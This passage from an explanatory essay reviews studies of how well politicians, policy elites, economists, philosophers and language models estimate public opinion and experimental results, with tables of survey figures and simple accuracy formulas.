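| Same-sex marriage | 57% | 50% |
| Abortion always available by choice | 55% | 46% |
| Legal status for working, taxpaying illegal immigrants | 46% | 37% |
| Letting police question anyone they think is in the country illegally | 38% | 50% |
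| Letting employers refuse to cover birth control on religious grounds | 44% | 47% |

The first five policies are liberal and the last two are conservative. In every case, the politicians thought the public was more conservative than it was. In 2012 they estimated that 32% of people in their districts wanted to abolish all federal welfare programs, but the true figure was about 9%.

Caution could produce a similar pattern, but it does not seem to explain all of the errors. Unsure politicians may guess close to 50%, which would underestimate support for popular liberal policies and overestimate support for unpopular conservative ones. Caution should not push a guess past 50%, yet the politicians put support for an assault rifle ban at 39% when a majority favored it. Their average estimate of support for legal status for immigrants was also further from 50% than the true figure. Answering 50%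 to all seven questions would have missed opinion in the average district by about 11 points, compared with about 14 for the politicians' average estimates.

The politicians' estimates rose steadily with actual support, so those in liberal districts gave higher figures for liberal policies than those in conservative districts. Politicians could rank districts fairly well, but often could not tell where a policy had majority support.

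Republicans made larger errors than Democrats, underestimating support for same-sex marriage by about 15 points compared with about 2. Where the public was evenly split, the average Republican thought opponents outnumbered supporters by nearly three to one. The difference between the parties remained when Broockman and Skovron looked only at districts where both parties' candidates had replied. Faulty polls can't explain this difference, because two people who give different estimates for the same district can't both be right. Projection can't fully explain the conservative bias either, because Democrats also overestimated conservatism on most issues.

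Politicians often rely on their staff to tell them what constituents think. In August 2016, Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes surveyed 101 senior congressional aides, about one in ten of those they contacted (*Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, 2018). The aides estimated their constituents' support for five policies that Congress had recently considered. 91% of them underestimated support for background checks on gun sales, and 78% underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide emissions. Actual support for background checks ranged from 73% to 95% across districts and states, while the aides' guesses covered almost the whole scale from 0% to 100%.

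Every Democratic aide underestimated support for repealing the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health reform, and nearly every Republican aide overestimated it. Across the five policies, aides' guesses were somewhat higher where support was higher, but this relationship mostly disappeared among aides of the same party. The aides may have known little about their constituents beyond which party they had elected.

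Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues considered whether the aides were thinking of their party's supporters rather than everyone in the district. All 18 aides they interviewed afterwards said they had understood the question to mean everyone. On carbon limits, the aides' guesses did not match opinion among their party's supporters either.

### Who politicians hear from

Congressional offices log calls, letters and emails, and count how many are for or against a bill. These counts often influence aides' advice on how to vote. An office may receive thousands of messages, but they all come from people who chose to write or call. Like the official's colleagues described earlier, these people are not a random sample.

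Broockman and Skovron suggest that politicians overestimate how conservative their constituents are because they hear more from Republicans. In a 2008 survey, Republican citizens were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their member of the House of Representatives. They were especially likely to contact fellow Republicans, which could explain why Republican politicians made larger errors.

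Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues also point to organised interests. Aides were less accurate if they had more contact with business and conservative groups than with liberal and mass-membership groups. In an experiment, aides were more likely to see a letter as representative of their constituents if it came from a business than if it came from ordinary constituents. A second experiment, which let aides admit to something without revealing their individual answers, indicated that about 45% had changed their opinion of a bill after a group donated to their member of Congress.

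Pilet, Sheffer and colleagues (2023), in *Do Politicians Outside the United States Also Think Voters Are More Conservative*, returned to the interviews with 866 politicians to test whether politicians elsewhere also overestimate how conservative voters are. They might not if the cause were the way conservative Americans organise. Overall, 81% of the politicians the researchers could analyse overestimated voters' conservatism, from 64% in Wallonia to 92% in Canada. The error was largest for pensions and retirement. Politicians on both the left and the right made it, and unlike in the United States, it was not consistently larger on the right.

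Immigration was the exception. Politicians in Canada and Germany thought the public was more liberal than it was, though those in Belgium and Switzerland still thought it was more conservative.

Pilet and colleagues also asked citizens whether they had contacted a politician in the past year. People with clearly conservative views on a proposal were generally no more likely to have made contact than people with clearly liberal views. Pensions were the main exception. Contact from citizens may therefore contribute to the error on some issues, but it can't be the general explanation outside the United States. The question didn't measure how forceful or memorable people's messages were, so a difference there would have been missed.

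No single explanation fits all these results, but projection fits some of them. Pilet and colleagues cite research showing that politicians tend to be slightly to the right of citizens on economic issues and more liberal on immigration. If politicians project their own views, they should overestimate conservatism on pensions and underestimate it on immigration, as the Canadians and Germans did. But Belgian and Swiss politicians overestimated conservatism on immigration, and left-wing politicians overestimated it on most issues.

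### Lobbyists, civil servants and journalists

Furnas and LaPira (2024), in *The people think what I think*, studied unelected people who shape policy in the United States, including lobbyists, senior civil servants, judges' clerks, think-tank researchers and political journalists. The participants said whether they supported each of ten policies and estimated what share of the public did. The researchers compared these estimates with a survey of likely voters.

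Participants tended to overestimate how many people shared their opinions. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Elites misperceive the public* (2024), Furnas said that people who strongly favored a policy overestimated public support for it by about 12 points, and people who strongly opposed it underestimated support by about as much. Those with weaker opinions made smaller errors in the same directions. *A Comment on "The People Think What I Think"* (Baldwin, Becker and colleagues, 2024), which re-examined the study, puts the study's own estimate at about ten points in each direction.

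The gap between strong supporters and strong opponents was therefore 20 to 25 points. This is within the 33 points that Dawes allows for people who know almost nothing, but that allowance hardly applies to people who follow politics for a living. Furnas and LaPira looked for groups that were less prone to the error and found none. Journalists and clerks, who are expected to keep their party loyalties out of their work, projected as much as openly partisan staff, and so did people with weak party loyalties.

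Unlike politicians, these elites did not overestimate conservatism overall, though Republicans slightly overestimated it and Democrats slightly underestimated it. Furnas suspects that elected politicians differ because they hear directly from constituents, and those who write in or attend meetings tend to be older, whiter and better off than the public. The overall result might also have been different with another list of policies, since Furnas recalled that about eight of the ten were associated with the Democratic Party.

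Some errors did not match the views of the people making the estimates. Democrats and Republicans alike overestimated support for a carbon tax and underestimated support for a wealth tax, so an adviser who consulted colleagues from both parties would have heard the same errors from each.

### Drawing public opinion with tokens

These surveys may make politicians look less knowledgeable than they are. A politician who thinks of a town as homeowners, students, shopkeepers and retired people, each with different views, may find it hard to combine those views into a single number. Politicians may also think less carefully about a survey question than about a real decision.

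Political scientists tested this objection on Canadian municipal politicians in a study published in 2026. They first confirmed that the politicians made the usual error. In surveys of 1,865 politicians from 2020 to 2023, the politicians placed their average constituent too far to the right, by about as much as Canadian men and women differ on the left-right scale. About 30% put their constituents on the wrong side of the midpoint between left and right.

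In early 2024, 788 politicians answered the question in two ways. One was the usual single number for the average constituent. For the other, they had 20 tokens, each representing 5% of residents, and placed them along the scale to show how many people held each position. The researchers then calculated the average position of the tokens. Suppose, for example, that the scale runs from 0 (left) to 10 (right), and a politician puts four tokens at 2, six at 4, six at 6 and four at 9. The average is

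(4 × 2 + 6 × 4 + 6 × 6 + 4 × 9) / 20 = 104/20 = 5.2.

If asked for a single number, the same politician might answer 6.5, because the first residents to come to mind are those represented by the four tokens at 9, who complain at every council meeting.

Politicians' single-number estimates were too conservative by 0.67 points on average, while their token averages were too conservative by only 0.19 points. Accuracy improved most among centrist and right-leaning politicians, although their token averages were still too conservative.

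To find out why the tokens helped, the researchers randomised the order of the two tasks. Politicians who placed the tokens first then gave more accurate single numbers, which showed about two thirds of the improvement. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from thinking harder about who lives in the town, and the rest from not having to summarise everyone in one number. Another possibility is that politicians scattered the tokens carelessly across the scale, which would produce an average near the middle, close to the truth in any town that is moderate on average.

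The order in which politicians placed the tokens shows how two errors combine. They started with residents whose views were close to their own, as projection would predict. The influence of their own views had faded almost completely by the last few tokens, but by then they were adding too many conservatives. The two errors roughly cancelled out for left-leaning politicians, who began too far to the left and ended too far to the right. Right-leaning politicians began on the right and moved further right, so their errors added up.

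These results suggest that earlier studies exaggerated how badly politicians misjudge the public, though it is unclear by how much. The Canadian politicians described people's general position between left and right, whereas politicians in most of the earlier studies estimated what percentage of people supported a policy. Estimating a percentage doesn't require averaging different positions, so the tokens might help less. Even if more careful thought halved the error on background checks in Broockman and Skovron's study, an error of 18 points would remain. The researchers also didn't give the task to ordinary citizens. If citizens improved as much as politicians, politicians would still have little advantage over them.

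How politicians think at work also matters. A politician who considers each group of residents before a vote may judge as well as the token averages suggest, but one with two minutes between meetings may rely on the kind of quick guess that produced the larger errors.

### Giving politicians the polls

Kalla and Porter (2020), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, tested whether showing politicians accurate figures would improve their estimates. In two field experiments, they invited 2,346 sitting US legislators to view an online dashboard of their constituents' opinions. Only 11% used it in the first experiment and 2.3% in the second, and those who did were no more accurate afterwards.

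Because so few legislators looked at the polls, the finding about accuracy is less certain than the finding that most didn't look. Broockman and Skovron's survey also gives reason to doubt that access to polls is enough to make politicians' estimates accurate. Most of the politicians surveyed had commissioned no polls, and those who had commissioned more were not significantly more accurate.

Pereira (2021), in *Understanding and Reducing Biases in Elite Beliefs About the Electorate*, attributes politicians' errors to having more contact with some groups of voters than with others and to projecting their own preferences onto the public. Polls can make up for unequal contact because they include people who never write to a politician. They may do less to reduce projection, since feedback did not significantly reduce it among the students Krueger and Clement tested.

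Information can affect politicians' behaviour when it concerns a decision they are about to make. Broockman and Skovron cite field experiments in which a single poll, or a few dozen calls from constituents, changed how legislators voted. In one, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson gave New Mexico state legislators information about opinion in their districts. A legislator facing a vote may have more use for one relevant figure than for a dashboard covering many issues. The phone-call experiments are less reassuring, because a few dozen callers could mislead a legislator about what the district wants.

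Correcting politicians' mistaken beliefs about voters doesn't always change their opinions. In *Correcting misperceptions of out-partisans decreases American legislators' support for undemocratic practices* (2023), Druckman, Kang and colleagues corrected legislators' beliefs about the other party's supporters, which reduced the legislators' support for undemocratic practices. But research by Adam Thal, also covered by the Niskanen Center, found that politicians overestimated their constituents' financial difficulties and that correcting this did little to change their views. Legislators may tolerate undemocratic practices because they expect the other side to use them, so learning otherwise removes that reason. Politicians' views on economic policy may rest on values that don't change when they see a more accurate figure.

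### Foreign policy professionals

People who work on foreign policy misjudge the public at least as badly as politicians do on domestic issues, even though they have had polls on foreign policy for decades. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a research organisation, surveys both the American public and people it calls foreign policy opinion leaders, who work in Congress, government agencies, universities, think tanks, the media and interest groups. An analysis published in 2026 compared the two groups on 24 questions asked between 2004 and 2024, covering 4,852 leaders and 13,687 members of the public.

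The leaders' average estimates had almost no correlation with actual support (0.06). The leaders consistently thought the public was more isolationist than it was. On average, 80% of them underestimated support for policies that involve the United States in the world, such as joining international agreements, and 93% overestimated support for policies of withdrawal, such as reducing the country's commitment to NATO.

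Leaders' errors were mostly the opposite of projection, because even those who favored an internationalist policy underestimated public support for it. Leaders who opposed the policy gave still lower estimates. Both groups appear to have relied on a stereotype of the public as inward-looking, much as the World Bank's staff expected poor people to feel helpless. People may project onto those they see as similar to themselves and use stereotypes for those they see as different. For example, a lobbyist might project their own views on taxes onto voters, while a diplomat who sees the public as uninformed about foreign affairs might rely on a stereotype.

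In an experiment in the 2018 surveys, the leaders and members of the public read about an African country that had invaded a weaker neighbor. Some read that NATO supported military action and others that NATO opposed it. Participants said whether the United States should send troops to push the invaders out, and estimated how much of the public would support doing so. Public support for sending troops was 19 points higher when NATO supported action, but the leaders' estimates of that support rose by only 4 points. In both versions, the leaders underestimated public support by about 15 points more than members of the public did. The most educated participants made the largest errors, perhaps because they had heard the most about American isolationism.

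Leaders who thought the public was generally isolationist made larger errors in estimating its views on this conflict, and the same belief may lead officials to dismiss polls that contradict it. In 1993 the Clinton administration decided to withdraw US troops from Somalia after 18 American soldiers died in a battle in Mogadishu. The researcher Cori Dauber argued in 2001 that officials had assumed the public would turn against the mission, although polls at the time showed Americans were far more willing to continue it than the White House believed.

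## Prediction contests in which specialists do better

Politicians predict public opinion only slightly better than citizens do, and American foreign policy leaders predicted it worse than the public did. Other specialists have done much better in prediction contests, where researchers run a survey or an experiment and ask specialists and lay people to forecast the results. Everyone reads the same description of the study, and the researchers score the forecasts against the actual results.

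### School spending in Germany

Grewenig, Gründler and colleagues (2026), in *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy*, report a contest held in Germany in 2020. They asked 3,133 adults whether public spending on schools should rise, fall or stay the same. A random third got no further information, another third learned that Germany spent €7,300 per student a year, and the rest could click a button to see that figure. They also asked 127 economics professors and a separate sample of 1,024 adults to forecast how many people in each group would want higher spending.

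| Group | Wanted higher spending | Economists' average forecast | Public's average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 77% | 65% | 47% |
| Told the current figure | 59% | 49% | 41% |
| Could click to see the figure | 72% | 53% | 40% |

Across the three groups, the economists' average forecast missed by about 14 points and the public's by about 27, while answering 50% every time would have missed by 19. The economists' average correctly predicted which side the majority would be on in two of the three groups, and the public's did so in none. Individual forecasters miss by more than their group's average does, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the 18-point error of individual politicians.

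Projection can't explain why the public's forecasts were so low. The forecasters came from a population in which 77% wanted higher spending. If everyone had treated their own answer as a sample of one, as Dawes suggested, the average forecast would have been 0.77 × 67 + 0.23 × 33, or about 59%. The actual average was 47%. Many supporters of higher spending must therefore have thought their view was much less common than it was.

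The economists' lead was less consistent in predicting the effect of the information. Telling people the current figure lowered support by 18 points. The economists had predicted a drop of 16 points and the public 6. Letting people click for the figure lowered support by 5 points, and the public's forecast of 7 was closer than the economists' 12.

The economists may have overestimated people's curiosity. Only 23% of the people who could click to see the figure did so. If seeing it lowers support by 18 points, support across the whole group should fall by about 4 points, close to the actual drop. The economists forecast a drop of 16 points among people who see the figure and 12 points across the group, which implies that three quarters would click.

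Grewenig and colleagues also asked the forecasters how they had reached their answers. At least half of the lay forecasters relied on gut feeling, while at least two thirds of the economists who explained their method used knowledge or deduction. Lay people who used knowledge or deduction forecast 57% support in the group with no information, compared with 44% among those who relied on gut feeling. But the 15 economists who relied on gut feeling forecast 71%, slightly closer to the actual level of support than the economists who used knowledge or deduction. With so few people, the difference may be due to chance, but it provides no evidence that careful reasoning made the economists accurate.

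Deduction can also lead to the wrong answer. One forecaster reasoned that support might be lowest among people who had to click for the figure, because it would surprise them most. Support in that group was 13 points higher than among people who read the figure without having to click.

About 5,150 other adults made the same forecasts under conditions meant to improve accuracy. Offering €1 for an accurate answer raised the average forecast to 50%, from 47% in the group with no information. Having people answer the spending survey themselves first raised it to 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. Telling people that 78% had wanted higher spending in a similar 2019 survey raised it the most, to 53%.

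Anyone who repeated the 2019 figure would have missed by one point and easily beaten the average economist. But the forecasters moved only about a fifth of the way from 47% to 78%. Like the managers who neglected market research, they made little use of an excellent base rate. The economists did not receive the 2019 figure, so the contest can't show whether they would have used it better.

### Pressing keys for money or charity

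*Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2018) reports forecasts of behaviour rather than opinions. Nearly 10,000 online workers pressed two keys in turn for ten minutes, scoring a point for each pair of presses. Their instructions varied between 18 conditions. For instance, some workers got a bonus for every 100 points, while others earned money for a charity. DellaVigna and Pope showed forecasters the average scores in three conditions and asked them to predict the other 15. The forecasters were 208 academics, mostly economists and psychologists, 465 students, and 762 other online workers.

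The average score was about 1,900 points. Individual academics' forecasts were off by about 170 points on average, and online workers' by about 270. But academics were no better than lay people at ranking the conditions from least to most effective. In both groups, individual rankings had an average correlation of about 0.4 with the true ranking. The online workers' averaged forecasts ranked the conditions better than the academics' averaged forecasts did, with a correlation of 0.95 compared with 0.83.

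A made-up example with three conditions shows how the two scores can disagree.

| | Condition A | Condition B | Condition C | Average error | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual score | 1,600 | 1,900 | 2,100 | | |
| Academic's forecast | 1,700 | 2,000 | 1,950 | 117 | B and C reversed |
| Online worker's forecast | 1,300 | 1,600 | 1,800 | 300 | Correct |

A quarter of the online workers in the study underestimated the average score across the 15 conditions by 200 points or more, which almost none of the academics did. DellaVigna and Pope suggest that the answer sliders may have caused this, because they started on the left and people had to drag them towards higher scores. If so, part of the academics' advantage came from the design of the form.

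A correct ranking is enough to choose between two bonus schemes, but not to decide whether either will pay for itself. Lay people don't always rank options well, though. In Germany, the public wrongly expected that letting people click for information would lower support more than simply giving it to them, while the economists ranked the two correctly.

Academic credentials did not help identify good forecasters. Full professors were slightly less accurate than assistant professors, and the most cited academics did no better than the least cited. Academics who had published on a topic were no better at forecasting the conditions related to it. The companion paper, *What Motivates Effort?* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2018), reports that many of the academics wrongly expected payment to weaken people's existing motivation, and that psychologists and economists made similar forecasts. The German economists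 who specialised in education did no better than their colleagues, although there were only nine such specialists.

Accuracy on a single test question was a much better sign of skill. Forecasters had seen how hard people worked for no bonus, 1 cent and 10 cents per 100 points, so they could estimate the result for 4 cents with simple arithmetic. Those who came close tended to do well on the other questions too. The researchers used accuracy on this question, along with signs such as confidence and time taken, to pick the most promising fifth of the students, who were about 15% more accurate than the academics. The most promising fifth of the online workers were individually almost as accurate as the academics, and averages of 20 such workers were more accurate than averages of 20 academics. Online workers' forecasts also cost much less to collect than professors', as do those of language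 models, which the next section covers.

### Why averages beat most individuals

The average of all 208 academics' forecasts was off by 93 points, a smaller error than 96% of the academics made individually. As with politicians' estimates, averaging cancels out random errors but not shared ones.

A rough formula separates the two kinds of error. Suppose that the 93 points left after averaging everyone are the shared part, and that the rest of each person's error is independent of everyone else's. If errors combine in the way standard deviations do, the average of *n* forecasts should miss by about

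√(93² + (169² − 93²) / *n*),

where 169 is the average error of a single academic. The formula gives 112 points for five academics and 98 for 20. When DellaVigna and Pope drew groups of these sizes at random, the errors were 114 and 99. Asking five people instead of one therefore brings more than two thirds of the possible improvement, and asking 200 instead of 20 brings very little.

In a typical condition, 37% of the academics beat the average forecast, but they were mostly different people from one condition to the next. The average forecast did better overall because it was rarely far off.

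In Germany, the shared error was much larger. The average forecast of 1,024 adults was 47%, while the true figure was 77%. Adding more adults with the same misconception would not have helped.

### Philosophers and imaginary cases

Experimental philosophers survey ordinary people about imaginary cases. In one well-known case, the chairman of a company approves a plan purely for profit, knowing that it will harm the environment. In another version, the plan will help the environment, and the chairman again cares only about profit. People are much more likely to say that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally than that the chairman helped it intentionally.

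Researchers have often called such results surprising. In *The Folk Probably Do Think What You Think They Think*, Dunaway, Edmonds and Manley (2013) tested this by asking philosophers to predict the results of four such studies and to skip any they had heard of. The 331 respondents were academics and graduate students at highly ranked, English-speaking departments. For the study about the chairman, they had to say whether people would answer yes more often about harm, more often about help, or about equally often. Random guessing would be right a third of the time, but 79% of the philosophers were right. Between 84% and 93% were right on the other three studies.

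Liao's *Are Philosophers Good Intuition Predictors?* re-analysed the data and found individual philosophers less impressive. Among the 237 who had made at least three predictions, only 48% got them all right, and the median philosopher got about one in five wrong. The majority's prediction was right for all four studies, but a philosopher writing alone about what "we would ordinarily say" can't rely on the majority and may not know which of their own predictions are wrong.

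The study also had no lay comparison group. Liao notes that untrained people usually beat chance when they predict the results of psychology studies, so the philosophers' success may reflect an ordinary ability to guess what others think. The sample provides little evidence about philosophers elsewhere, and four studies are too few to represent the field. The task was fairly easy, because the philosophers had to predict only the direction of a difference, not its size. Philosophers did badly when Bourget and David Chalmers asked them to estimate how common various views were among their own colleagues.

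Joshua Knobe, who ran the original chairman study, has had trouble predicting even the direction of results. In *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable*, he reviews a series of experiments that tested whether irrelevant changes in the situation affect people's judgements. He says he expected a large effect in every one, but the experiments did not find those effects.

### What households would pay to protect the Amazon

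Environmental economists often ask people how much they would pay to protect something they will never visit. Surveying many countries is expensive, so some researchers ask specialists to predict the answers. In a Delphi exercise, specialists answer independently, see the others' answers without names, and may then revise their own. *A Delphi Exercise as a Tool in Amazon Rainforest Valuation* reports predictions from more than 200 specialists in 36 countries about what households in their own countries would pay to preserve the Amazon rainforest. Their average predictions ranged from $4 to $36 a year in 12 Asian countries and reached nearly $100 in Canada, Germany and Norway.

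Dugstad and Navrud surveyed 300 people in Norway in 2018 about the same two preservation plans to check the Norwegian specialists' predictions (*The Reliability of Delphi Surveys and Benefit Transfer to Predict Outcomes*, 2022). A 2019 draft, *How Reliable are Expert Predictions of Households’ Willingness-to-Pay*, reports that the specialists' predictions were off by 2% to 31%, while estimates based on a North American survey and adjusted for income were off by 43% to 131%.

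Only three Norwegian specialists took part, and they made their predictions about six years before the survey, so their accuracy could partly be luck. Dugstad and Navrud therefore also compared the survey with specialists' predictions for similar countries, and they recommend more tests before anyone relies on the method. They didn't ask lay people to make the same predictions.

The survey also recorded what people said they would pay, without requiring them to pay it. The average excluded people who refused to pay on principle, such as those who thought the Amazon countries should cover the cost. A specialist who has run many such surveys may know their usual results without knowing how much people really value a rainforest.

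### What might explain the specialists' success

Knowledge of similar surveys is the explanation with the most direct support. Seeing the 2019 figure made German lay people more accurate, and the researchers chose at random who saw it, so the improvement was not due to differences between people. But it reduced their average error by only about 4 points, far less than the gap between them and the economists. The non-experimental evidence is mixed. Philosophers who had heard of at least one of the four studies got 86% of their predictions about the others right, compared with 79% for those who had heard of none. But German lay people who said they knew of related research did worse than those who didn't, and only 14% of the economists reported using such knowledge. Dugstad and Navrud assume that valuation specialists draw on the studies they have run and read, but did not test this.

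Researchers have also tested whether paying people to try harder makes their predictions more accurate. The German €1 reward helped a little, while DellaVigna and Pope found that offering online workers up to $5 for accuracy made no difference. APSA's *How Accurate Are Beliefs About the Politics of Others?* describes an experiment in which payment made Americans' guesses about other people's politics more accurate, but not dramatically. Lack of effort is therefore unlikely to explain the gap in Germany, where 91% of lay people said they had made an effort, compared with 77% of the economists.

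Numeracy may matter, but none of these contests measured it. German adults who had qualified for university forecast 52% support in the group with no information, while other adults forecast 44%. This is only weak evidence that numeracy matters, because education affects more than skill with numbers.

The benefit of regular feedback is also mostly conjecture. DellaVigna and Pope suspect that forecasters would improve considerably if they made more predictions and learned how they had done. The small gain from feedback among Krueger and Clement's students came within a single session. Social scientists now routinely collect forecasts before results are known. For example, *Financial Literacy Education Forecast Survey* (Shen, Lyu and Voss, 2026) invited experts to predict the results of a trial on financial education. Such records could show whether forecasters improve over several years.

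All the contests used well-defined questions, usually with the exact wording that the original participants had read. None compared clear questions with vague ones, so we can't tell from them whether clarity improves predictions. Clarity can't be enough by itself, because politicians predicted poorly even when Walgrave and colleagues asked them precise questions.

The specialists may also differ in where they learn about the public. Economists and valuation researchers often work with representative samples, while politicians hear mostly from people who choose to contact them. This would explain why general training in economics helped in Germany and a career spent meeting voters helped so little. Nobody has tested the idea directly. The World Bank's staff are a possible counterexample, because they misjudged poor people's views even though the Bank runs many household surveys.

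## Language models as predictors of what people value

Specialists may do well in prediction contests partly because they know the results of similar surveys. Developers train language models on more survey reports than any specialist could read, and asking a model costs almost nothing. A designer who wants to know how the public wants a chatbot to behave could ask a model instead of guessing.

### Three ways to ask

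The simplest method is to ask a language model what percentage of a population holds a view. Researchers can score the answer as they would a politician's estimate, by how far it is from the poll result.

In the second method, the model answers as a described person, such as a 45-year-old Republican nurse in Ohio. Researchers repeat this with hundreds of descriptions to make a "silicon sample", then count the answers as if they came from a poll. They may check whether the totals match a real poll, whether opinions vary as much as real people's do, or whether the simulated people hold realistic combinations of views.

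The third method gives the model a real person's interview or earlier survey answers and has it answer new questions as that person would. This makes the model a "digital twin" of the person. The twin is usually scored by how often it gives the same answer as the person. The personalised patient preference predictors described earlier would be digital twins.

A model can do well at matching individuals and badly at matching the overall total, or the reverse. Suppose that 60% of people support a policy. If every simulated person supports it, 60% of them match the real people they stand for, but the total is 40 points too high. If the model makes a random 60% of its simulated people supporters, the total is exactly right, but on average only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of individuals match. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) describes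 how rewording a prompt to match more individuals can likewise make the overall spread of answers less accurate.

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared the first two methods on 59 questions from an American survey about economics. It measured error as the share of respondents who would have to change their answer for the prediction to match the survey. Guessing that all answers were equally popular gave an error of 27%. One assistant model had an error of 19% when it estimated percentages and 43% when it answered as individual people. Claude Opus 4.6, tested only on estimating percentages, had the lowest error, at 14%.

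Base models, which are trained only to predict text, were better at answering as people would than the assistants made from them by further training, called post-training. The assistants' answers were much more alike, and they roughly doubled the differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans.

### Simulated people

Other studies have also found that simulated people are too similar to one another. In *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), 33% of real respondents said they were "quite interested" in politics, compared with 80% of those simulated with Gemini and 89% of those simulated with GPT-5-mini. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (Lam, Voo and Ma, 2026), models simulating a national sample in Singapore estimated average opinions moderately well but understated how much people disagreed.

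In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) tested whether simulated Americans had realistic combinations of views. They measured how far real people's answers to 100 questions were from those of the most similar simulated person, and divided this by the distance to the most similar other real person. A score of 1 would mean that the simulated people were as good as a second sample of real ones. On questions about social and political values, six models scored between 1.20 and 1.28. A simple program that drew each answer separately from the real totals, ignoring any connection between answers, did better, scoring 1.16. The program had the advantage of knowing the totals, and some stronger models and longer prompts came close to its score or beat it.

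Digital twins are given more information about each person. Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and built twins from the interviews. The twins reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later, according to *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction*. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that twins given only demographic details reached 74%, so much of the accuracy did not depend on the interview.

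As with surrogates, such scores can look high simply because most people give the same answer. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) therefore tested, for each question, whether people who gave higher answers than others had digital twins that did too. The correlation was modest, about as strong as the one between height and intelligence.

A designer choosing a default for millions of users mainly needs to know how many people want it, so the first method fits best. Twins would be more useful for a chatbot that adapts to each user.

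### How many respondents a model is worth

Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, tested 16 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, mostly by asking for percentages. They expressed accuracy as the number of randomly chosen people whose answers would give an equally accurate estimate. For a yes-or-no question where a share *p* of people say yes, a source with a typical (root-mean-square) error of *E* is worth

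*p*(1 − *p*) / *E*²

respondents. If opinion is split 60 to 40, a model worth 23 respondents has a typical error of √(0.24 / 23), or about 10 points.

| Source of the prediction | Worth in respondents |
|---|---|
| Equal shares for every answer | 4 |
| Average result of other questions with the same answer options | 8 |
| Another population's answer to the same question | 10 |
| Individual models, 961 older questions | 6 to 23 |
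| All 16 models combined, older questions | 25 |
| Individual models, 250 new poll questions | 7 to 49 |

The politicians' estimates in the study by Walgrave and colleagues were off by 17.6 percentage points on average. Since *p*(1 − *p*) is never more than 0.25, an individual estimate was about as accurate as a survey of at most 0.25 / 0.176², or about eight, respondents. The politicians and the models answered different questions, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that the best models would beat most politicians.

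Models can score well on old surveys by memorising the published results. Claude Fable 5.2's predictions were as accurate as a sample of 345 respondents on 21 questions from the General Social Survey, a well-known American survey, but only as accurate as 13 to 79 respondents on the other six survey programmes. The new polls took place in October and November 2026, after all the models had been trained, so the models couldn't have memorised the results.

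Most of the new polls came from the United States and Western Europe, where the models did best. On surveys of Africa and Latin America, and on a set of questions from around the world, even the best model was only as accurate as a survey of 13 to 17 respondents. Accuracy also varied greatly between questions, with the worst tenth of the best model's predictions accounting for half of its total squared error.

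Asking several models helps very little, because they make the same mistakes. When the best model missed by more than five points, the second-best model missed in the same direction 93% of the time.

A model may also have a small average error without predicting much better than a constant guess. Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, asked four models to predict what share of the population residents of each of 125 countries thought would give 1% of their income to fight climate change. Given each country's actual willingness to give and other national data, Claude 3.5 Haiku missed by 5.1 percentage points on average. Guessing the 125-country average for every country would have missed by 5.4. Without the figures on actual willingness, the models' predictions had almost no correlation with the survey results.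 These were small or older models, and newer ones might do better.

### Forecasts of experiments

In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the responses of many different Americans in 70 survey experiments. The simulated effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, matching or exceeding the accuracy of human forecasters. The published version, *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), describes GPT-4's accuracy as similar to that of pooled human forecasts. The correlation remained high for studies that were not public when GPT-4's training data ended.

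GPT-4's predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones, according to Steve Bickley, an economics researcher who reviewed the study. GPT-4 was better at ranking messages than at predicting how much difference they would make. Bickley also notes that accuracy was somewhat higher for white and Republican samples, and that combining GPT-4's forecasts with people's was more accurate than either alone. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes another test, in which GPT-4 predicted the outcomes of 319 field experiments with about 78% accuracy but did worse on studies of gender and non-Western countries.

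Newer models can also predict the size of effects. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) gave models the plans of economics studies whose results appeared after the models' training data ended. On 862 questions from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra's average error was 0.098 standard deviations, compared with 0.122 for always predicting the average effect in the other papers. Vivalt did not have people forecast the same results.

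### False consensus in language models

In *People will agree what I think*, Choi, Hong and Kim (2025) used the four stories from the 1977 study by Ross and colleagues to test whether models show a false consensus effect. They had four models play 40 students, split equally between men and women and between Koreans and European Americans.

The models' choices varied too little for the usual comparison. In the supermarket story, for example, all 40 of GPT-4's students agreed to appear in the commercial and all 40 of Claude 3 Opus's refused. So Choi and colleagues told the models which option the student had chosen and asked what percentage of people would agree. The table shows how many percentage points higher the estimate for an option was when the student had chosen it.

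| | Term paper | Supermarket | Traffic ticket | Space programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.3 | 8.3 | 2.5 | 20.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 20.0 | 25.5 | 0.0 | 9.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 11.3 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 17.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.9 | 40.5 | 9.3 | 3.3 |
| Students in 1977 | 21.5 | 18.3 | 20.1 | about 9 |

(Choi and colleagues give 17.2 for the 1977 students in the space story, but this appears to be the average of all four stories. The other three gaps imply a figure of about 9.)

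Each model showed a statistically significant effect in three of the four stories, usually smaller than the students'. The gaps don't prove that the models reasoned badly, because only Mixtral's, at 40 points, exceeds the 33-point limit from Dawes's argument.

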